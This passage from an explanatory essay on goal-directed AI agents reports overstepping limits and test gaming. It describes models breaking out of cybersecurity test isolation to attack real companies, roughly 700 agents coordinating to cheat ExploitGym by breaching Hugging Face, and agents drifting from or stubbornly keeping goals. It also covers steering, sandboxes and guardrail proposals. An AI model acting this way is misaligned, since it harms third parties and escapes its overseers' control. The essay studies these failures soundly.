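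Their figures are less certain than they look, because two models that judged the answers agreed on only 55% of them at the peak. Written answers also show less about control than what an agent does when it has tools and its route to a goal is blocked. But together the two studies make it hard to argue either that instruction followers reliably seek power or that they stay within their instructions.

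### When the goal gives way during a long run

A subgoal can also displace the goal it was meant to serve. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes, rewarding it for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model agent was similarly drawn to goal-like objects that had no use in its task. The paper suggests that the model associates keys with progress in games.

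In a language model agent, the displacement can happen within a single run, without further training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with the goal of reducing carbon emissions. The prompt told them to temporarily pursue profit first. Once they had met a financial target, they had to return to the original goal by buying low-emission stocks and selling the others.

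The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few old holdings. The other agents also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the original instruction's distance in the text was probably not the main cause. When they filled the phase with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

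Models released in 2025 kept to their goals better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told them to maximise profit, sent them messages urging them to care about emissions, and found essentially no drift over 30 rounds. But many of these models drifted when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the stock-trading experiments. An agent that keeps to its goal when working alone may therefore lose it when continuing another agent's work.

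### Test tasks that ended in real break-ins

In 2026, several companies found that models taking cybersecurity tests had broken into real systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four of its own incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, a model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

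In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think they were attacking part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after a fuller investigation. It concluded that the models tended to discount evidence that the systems they attacked were real, and recklessly kept trying to solve their tasks even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

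The assigned goal was harmless and the models never abandoned it, but it left the means unstated, and there were real victims. When Anthropic recreated similar conditions in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because another program was trying to provoke such behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was artificial.

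### Did these agents have aims of their own?

The best-known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a test called ExploitGym escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) summarises an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. The agents had found a way to cheat that would let them recover the answer to any task in the test.

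News reports said that the agents had gone rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward disagreed: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley compared the agents to a dog asked to fetch a ball. If someone leaves the gate open, the dog may bring one back from the park, and nobody would call it rogue. The computer scientist Cal Newport likewise blamed careless testing, since ExploitGym asks agents to find ways into computer systems.

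Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model developed malicious goals. He also rejected the idea that the agents simply did as they were told, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that misalignment "was always going to work" this way, with an AI doing only what it was told. In its account, training on tasks such as coding and hacking instils a general drive to succeed, which can then apply to whatever task a user sets.

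Both sides mostly accept that the agents were pursuing their assigned task. They still disagree about whether the task's loose wording explains the behaviour, or whether training had also given the agents a disposition that no instruction mentioned.

Anthropic's evidence suggests the answer varies by model. Claude Opus 4.7 fits the over-literal reading fairly well. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 fits this reading poorly, because clearer signs that the systems were real hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

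A simulation based on the Hugging Face attack gives more direct evidence that training matters. None of the eight standard Claude models carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in environments that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. The task was the same, so its wording cannot explain the difference.

A drive to succeed at any task is not a goal that the agent has set, and without a task the agent would have nothing to aim at. Of the five parts of goal-setting, this drive comes closest to a standard of preference. It was produced by training, and users did not choose it and cannot see it in the prompt. An agent can therefore act outside its users' control without having chosen any final goal of its own.

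### What external goals do secure

Goals from outside still have practical advantages over self-set ones. People know where to change the goal and can test the agent on a list of goals in advance, and the agent has a natural stopping point.

Someone can change the first household robot's goal by changing a sentence. The third robot's next goal depends on a formula and a long record of attempts, so its developers would have to work out what any edit would do. But changing the sentence helps only if the sentence controls the robot's behaviour. It often did not for the robot policies that went for their old targets.

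Similarly, language models can keep pursuing an old goal after being given a new one. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text, to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, as did a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting. GPT-5.1 kept its goal under pressure but changed it when the prompt changed, so an agent that resists drift is not necessarily harder to redirect.

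Retraining an agent may not fully replace its goal. Brown and Young trained most of their agents to find one object, then retrained them to find a different one. After retraining, the agents still favoured features of the first object, even those the second object lacked.

Developers can test an agent on every goal before use if the list of goals is short. They could try all forty of the household robot's sentences, but never every instruction that BabyAI allows. Even a short list, though, doesn't determine the situations in which the agent will pursue its goals. Jiang and colleagues used ten simulated scenes with six objects each, which makes 60 combinations of scene and target. The usual test covers ten of these, and the policies did almost perfectly on it. Similarly, Anthropic's testing before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had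 no solution within its permitted scope.

A goal's test of success determines when the agent can stop. After an instruction follower has cleaned a table as told, it has no reason to continue until someone gives it another instruction, and SIMA 2's developers trained it to stay still after finishing a task. A goal such as maximising profit has no stopping point, and other goals have one that the agent cannot reach. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after its target became inaccessible, and tried seven more times later in the run. It had no way to do so, and it went on to break into other organisations' systems. A time limit or a working way to give up could have ended the run, but developers have to provide these separately from the goal.

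## How can people steer an agent that chooses its own goals?

An agent that decided everything alone would be useless and perhaps dangerous, so Sigaud and colleagues looked for ways to influence an agent's choices without making them for it. They drew on Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that people could teach a machine much as they teach a child.

Sigaud and colleagues call an agent that people could influence like this a teachable autotelic agent. A teacher could influence how the agent represents goals, as IMAGINE's partner did by choosing what to describe. A teacher could also influence how the agent samples goals, meaning how likely it is to choose each one. Suppose the household robot spends 84% of its attempts on stacking plates, but its user cares more about clean tables. The user could raise the chance that it chooses "wipe the table" and leave it free to try everything else.

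### Between free play and instruction

Children can learn by direct instruction, where a tutor sets each goal, or by free play, where they explore alone. In guided play, children explore and a tutor steps in to help them learn more from it. Sigaud and colleagues report that education researchers believe guided play works best. Instruction followers learn by direct instruction, and most autotelic agents learn by free play. As of 2021, hardly any AI agents learned by guided play.

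To find out what it would require, they drew up a checklist of 19 properties from research on how people teach children. Eleven describe the learner, four the tutor and four the exchange between them. The property closest to steering is motivation regulation, in which the tutor keeps the learner working on the tutor's goal when the learner would rather pursue its own. Human tutors do this by getting children interested, keeping them committed and stopping them from giving up in frustration.

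GANGSTR, the block-stacking agent, came closest to meeting the checklist. Together with its tutor, it had 11 of the properties fully and one in a preliminary form, while IMAGINE had five fully and three in a preliminary form. GANGSTR did not understand language, and it could not ask questions, tell the tutor what it was about to do, or work out why the tutor had suggested a goal. A user who says "wipe the table" just before guests arrive probably wants the crumbs off the chairs too, and an agent that cannot work out the reason for a request would miss that.

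The checklist covers learning but leaves out most safety concerns. None of its 19 properties concerns refusing a harmful goal or stopping on request, so an agent could have all of them and still be dangerous.

### A tutor that rarely steps in

In *Help Me Explore*, Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) tested how much guidance GANGSTR needed. The agent controls a simulated robot arm in front of five blocks, which start each episode unstacked. Like DECSTR, it records which blocks are close together and which are above others. Five blocks require 30 yes-or-no facts, which have about a billion possible combinations. Around 70,000 of these describe arrangements that the arm can physically build.

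GANGSTR keeps a map of the block arrangements it has discovered. Each link joins two arrangements that differ by the position of one block, and stores the agent's estimated success rate for moving that block. To plan a route to a complex arrangement, the agent multiplies the success rates along the way. In a test, it would therefore prefer three moves that each work 90% of the time (73% overall) to two moves that each work 60% of the time (36% overall).

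The tutor is a program with a complete map and a list of everything the agent has discovered so far. A tutor-led episode goes like this:

1. The tutor proposes an arrangement at the frontier of the agent's knowledge. The agent has already discovered it, and an undiscovered arrangement lies one block move away. An example is a tower of three blocks.
2. If the agent builds it, the tutor proposes the undiscovered arrangement, such as a tower of four.
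3. If the agent fails at the second goal, it remembers the pair and can practise both goals later on its own.

In the remaining episodes, the agent chooses its own goal. Half the time it rehearses a remembered pair, and otherwise it picks at random from the arrangements it has discovered.

Akakzia and colleagues varied the share of tutor-led episodes and trained five agents at each setting. They tested the agents on 11 classes of arrangement, including towers of up to five blocks, pyramids, and combinations of the two.

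| Tutor-led episodes | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never mastered the most complex classes |
| 0.1% | Began to master them, and did significantly better overall |
| 0.2% | Mastered all 11 classes |
| 5% and 20% | Learned faster than agents with a tutor in every episode |
| 100% | Learned more slowly than with 5% or 20% |

One tutor-led episode in 500 was therefore enough. Agents without a tutor never discovered towers of four or five. They found other arrangements, such as two separate towers of two, but could not reliably rebuild them. Agents with a tutor mastered these arrangements only after the tutor began suggesting them, so the suggestions also helped with goals the agents had already found. The advantage of a moderate share of tutor-led episodes over constant tutoring was that agents learned faster.

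Agents got more out of the tutor's rare suggestions when they could rehearse. Those that couldn't rehearse struggled when the tutor was present in 0.2% of episodes. At 20%, they still learned everything but took longer, while agents that rehearsed used up the tutor's suggestions about 30% of the way through training.

The researchers gave one agent the 11 classes in advance and let it choose among them by learning progress. It did better than an agent that chose at random, but worse than one that had a tutor in 0.2% of episodes. A likely reason is that the agent could only choose among arrangements it had already discovered, whereas the tutor could add new ones.

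This tutor had advantages that no human tutor has. It had complete information about the reachable arrangements and the agent's discoveries, and it sent goals in the agent's own format, a list of 30 facts, so the agent could not misinterpret them. The tutor and the agent also had the same objective, to cover as many arrangements as possible. The experiment shows that a few suggestions can greatly expand what an agent learns to do, but it provides no evidence that suggestions could turn an agent away from something it would otherwise pursue.

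### Weighing the agent's goals against the user's

GANGSTR always obeys its tutor, so the experiment didn't test arbitration, which is how an agent decides between its own goals and the ones people give it. Sigaud and colleagues suggest that arbitration would give agents a kind of personality, with some more teachable than others, as children are. Such agents would also have to communicate better, since a tutor would need to know whether the agent had accepted a suggestion. GANGSTR's unconditional obedience is safer for a user, but it also means the agent can't refuse a bad goal.

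*A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for robots to weigh goals. It starts from a purpose, which is what people want a robot to learn, do or avoid, stated without reference to any particular place. For example, the purpose "sort the fruit into containers" leads to the goal of putting apples in a pot and pears on a plate in one kitchen, and to the goal of putting bananas in a basket in another.

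The robot must have its own internal version of each purpose. Baldassarre and colleagues call this version a need if designers build it in, as with keeping the battery charged, and a mission if the robot acquires it from people while running. Needs and missions together are the robot's desires. The robot then discovers specific goals that satisfy these desires in its current environment. It is aligned with its user if both would count the same states of the world as success.

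How much freedom the robot should have depends on the purpose. Let $G$ be the set of goals that satisfy it in a given kitchen, $R(g)$ the robot's competence at goal $g$, and $\tau$ the competence that the user requires. A user who simply wants the fruit sorted needs the robot to master one of these goals:

$$\exists\, g \in G:\; R(g) > \tau$$

A user who wants the robot to learn to handle fruit, so that it is ready for later requests, needs it to master all of them, or as many as possible:

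$$\forall\, g \in G:\; R(g) > \tau$$

In the second case nobody has listed the goals, so a robot that can find and practise them by itself is much more useful.

### Arbitration with numbers

For purposes that the robot cannot pursue at the same time, Baldassarre and colleagues separate two numbers. The utility $U_i$ measures how desirable the current opportunity is for purpose $i$, and the priority $w_i$ measures how much that purpose matters compared with the others. One of their rules picks purpose $i$ with probability

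$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta w_i U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta w_j U_j}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the robot favour the highest-scoring purpose more strongly.

The framework's example is an imagined robot with a mission to visit a person during the day and a need to recharge. The user first gives visiting a priority of 10, while the designers have fixed recharging at 2. The robot keeps visiting and risks running out of power, so the user lowers the priority of visiting to 5.

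Suppose that a visit has a utility of 1, that recharging has a utility of 4 when the battery is low, and that $\beta$ is 1. With the original priorities, visiting scores 10 and recharging scores 8, so the robot chooses the visit 88% of the time despite its low battery. When the user changes only the priority of visiting, visiting scores 5 and the robot chooses it only 5% of the time. The robot still decides when to do each task, and when the battery is full and recharging has a utility of 0, it still chooses the visit more than 99% of the time.

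In the same scenario, the robot disturbs someone sleeping, and the user responds by giving night-time visits a negative utility. This discourages the visits but doesn't forbid them. If the utility is −1, approaching the sleeper subtracts 5 points. When the battery is low, recharging is worth 8, so if the only charger is beside the bed, going there still gains the robot 3 points. Baldassarre and colleagues also describe a strict ordering, in which the robot must satisfy high-priority purposes such as safety before it considers any others. That would keep the robot away from the bed, though it might then run out of power.

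The framework is theoretical, and its robot is only an example. The scenario assumes that a user watches the robot misbehave and knows which number to change. This assumption is reasonable if the robot only runs out of battery, but less reasonable if a mistake does harm the first time.

### From a spoken purpose to a drive

Few users would want to set utilities by hand. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, use language models to derive them from ordinary speech. The user discusses the purpose with the first model and decides when the model has understood it. A second model divides the purpose into missions, each with a weight. A third writes a drive function for each mission, a formula that equals zero when the robot has fulfilled the mission and grows as the situation gets further from fulfilling it. The robot earns reward for reducing its drives and has to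 learn which actions do so.

One of their examples is arranging two apples by colour, with the red apple on the right of the table and the green one on the left. The mission of holding the red apple has a weight of 0.2 and this drive:

$$D_{\text{hold}} = |h - 1| + |x_{\text{hand}} - x_{\text{red}}| + |y_{\text{hand}} - y_{\text{red}}|$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the gripper is holding something and 0 if it is empty. Suppose the empty hand is at (0.3, 0.4) and the apple at (0.2, 0.6). The drive is then 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3. It falls to 1 when the hand is over the apple and to 0 when the gripper closes on it. The mission of placing the apple on the right has a weight of 0.4 and a simpler drive:

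$$D_{\text{right}} = \max(0,\; 0.5 - x_{\text{red}})$$

The apple gives a drive of 0.3 at its starting position, and the drive falls to zero once the apple is at or past the middle of the table.

People can read these formulas to check what the robot will count as success, which is difficult when a neural network judges success. They can also find mistakes. For example, the green apple has a holding drive of the same form, but in the simplified version printed in the paper, $h$ doesn't depend on which object the gripper holds. A robot that held the red apple directly above the green one would bring the green apple's holding drive to zero without touching the green apple.

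The weights also need checking. They are meant to show how important each mission is, but the model's instructions also call for higher weights on later steps, so placing the green apple gets 0.8 and placing the red one gets 0.4. The user presumably cares about both equally. Because the weights partly reflect the order of steps, they could mislead the robot if it had to compare these missions with an unrelated one.

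### How well the translation works

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the dialogue on three tasks: arranging apples, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders by size. For each task they wrote 15 vague requests, such as "Place the apples where they belong", and a detailed reference description. They then scored how similar in meaning the model's final description was to the reference, with 1 meaning identical.

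The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. After a dialogue with the user, scores were consistently high on all three tasks. Showing the model a picture of the intended result significantly improved its descriptions on two tasks when there was no dialogue. When there was a dialogue, the picture made little difference to the final score but shortened the conversation from an average of 4.5 rounds to 3. Some conversations without a picture took as many as 11 rounds.

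This score measures how similar two sentences are, but very similar sentences can describe putting the apples on opposite sides of the table. The next test is more informative because an expert checked whether the missions and drives would produce the intended result. Dialogue made valid missions much more common. The drives were usually valid for sorting cylinders but failed in 6 of 15 cases for stacking, mostly because the description from the dialogue was still ambiguous.

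Translating a clear description several times gave essentially the same drives, but translating an ambiguous one often gave drives that differed from run to run. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues suggest that such disagreement could prompt the robot to ask the user another question, though they have not yet tested this.

The full system ran on a robot whose purpose was to put a red cylinder in a box and to press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the minimum possible.

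These tasks left the robot little to decide. The reference description for the apples specifies which one to grasp first and where to put it, so a robot that follows it is nearly an instruction follower. The dialogue improves reliability by removing ambiguity, but the ambiguity in a broad purpose gives the robot room to choose. The experiments don't show whether drives can keep a robot within a purpose as open as "learn to handle fruit".

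### What a robot misses when it stays on topic

A related experiment did use a broad purpose. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) told a simulated arm to "learn to manipulate blue objects", or to do the same with green ones, on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. A language model picked out the relevant cube, and the arm started each attempt near it. The robot still explored for novelty, but it also earned rewards for bringing its gripper within 15 centimetres of the cube and for lifting the cube at least 5 centimetres. The purpose therefore changed what the robot experienced, and because the robot took its practice goals from images of its own past experience, it also changed which goals the robot could choose.

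The researchers then tested the robot on 24 goals it had not known about while exploring. It did significantly better than two curiosity-driven robots on goals involving the cube its purpose involved. It even learned to put that cube in a box, which the others had not begun to learn. It did somewhat worse than they did on goals involving the other cube.

The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only three training runs per purpose. Only the focused robot was rewarded for lifting, and putting a cube in a box is mostly lifting. Part of the improvement may therefore come from that reward rather than the narrower focus.

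The loss on the other cube is a small example of a general objection to steering. In 2020, the AI researchers Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman described a tension between control and creativity in open-ended systems. Such systems are valuable because they find things their designers did not anticipate, so designers cannot tell in advance whether everything they find will be safe. Limits strict enough to prevent all unexpected behaviour would also prevent the discoveries that make these systems valuable.

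This loss is hard to measure. Cartoni and colleagues could count failures with the other cube because they had written goals for it, but they had none for the red cube, and people can't write a test for a discovery they haven't thought of. For example, an agent on the simulated island surprised the researchers by discovering a mid-jump throw. If they had asked that agent to lay out patterns on the ground, it would have had little reason to throw anything.

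But an agent without limits can also discover fewer useful things. The ScienceWorld agent that could adopt any outcome as a goal achieved none that the researchers cared about. GANGSTR discovered more with a tutor than without one. Its tutor added goals to those the agent already had, whereas Cartoni and colleagues drew their robot's attention away from some objects. Adding goals only takes up some of the agent's time, so the objection applies mainly to steering that narrows the agent's options.

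Narrowing the agent's range of goals is harder to avoid when the aim is safety, because there are some goals it should never try. Testing before release is also less reassuring for an agent that keeps inventing goals, since it may later pursue goals that did not exist when developers tested it.

### Limiting where the agent acts

Another approach is to let the agent choose any goal but restrict what it can affect. In *Is this machine playing?*, the engine that runs the island keeps each agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. In the main experiment, the agents could not reach the internet, each other's runs or the simulator's source code. Nobody intervened during their 30 hours. The researchers could replay everything the agents had done, and the hourly resets undid any damage to the island.

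People can also read and edit the notes an agent carries from one session to the next, which gives them another way to control it. The researchers removed individual skills and false beliefs this way, but from only three agents, and they did it to study learning rather than to improve safety.

*Is this machine playing?* tested what the agents did inside the sandbox, but not how hard it was to escape. In the early runs, before the researchers isolated the agents, some looked beyond the island. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests also relied on isolation, which failed because of a configuration mistake. The safety of a sandbox therefore depends on how it is set up, whether a person or the agent chooses the goals.

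Training in simulation also postpones part of the problem. A household robot could practise freely in a simulated kitchen, where broken plates do no harm, but it is useful only once it works in a real one. At that point, people could stop it from choosing new goals and let it use only the skills they had reviewed. The robot would then be an instruction follower, and a skill it learned in simulation might serve a different goal in the real kitchen.

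### Systems without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would avoid the problem by building systems that have no goals of their own. In 2025, they proposed a Scientist AI, which would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. In a kitchen, it could estimate how likely a stack of plates is to fall, but it would not try to stack them or prefer that they stay up. They also suggest using it as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if the chance is too high.

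An agent that only follows instructions can still adopt harmful subgoals or pursue a task recklessly. The 2025 proposal therefore goes further than taking away an agent's choice of goals. It describes a system that only answers questions and so has no task to pursue. The proposal was a research plan and did not show that a highly capable system of this kind would remain free of goals during training.

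A person or a program still has to act on the answers. If people do, they choose the goals and set the pace, which may be too slow for a robot that has to catch a falling plate. If a program does, the combined system may become an agent again. For example, a few lines of code could repeatedly ask which movement is most likely to get the plates stacked, and then carry out the answer. The code and the question-answering system would together be pursuing a goal set by the programmer.
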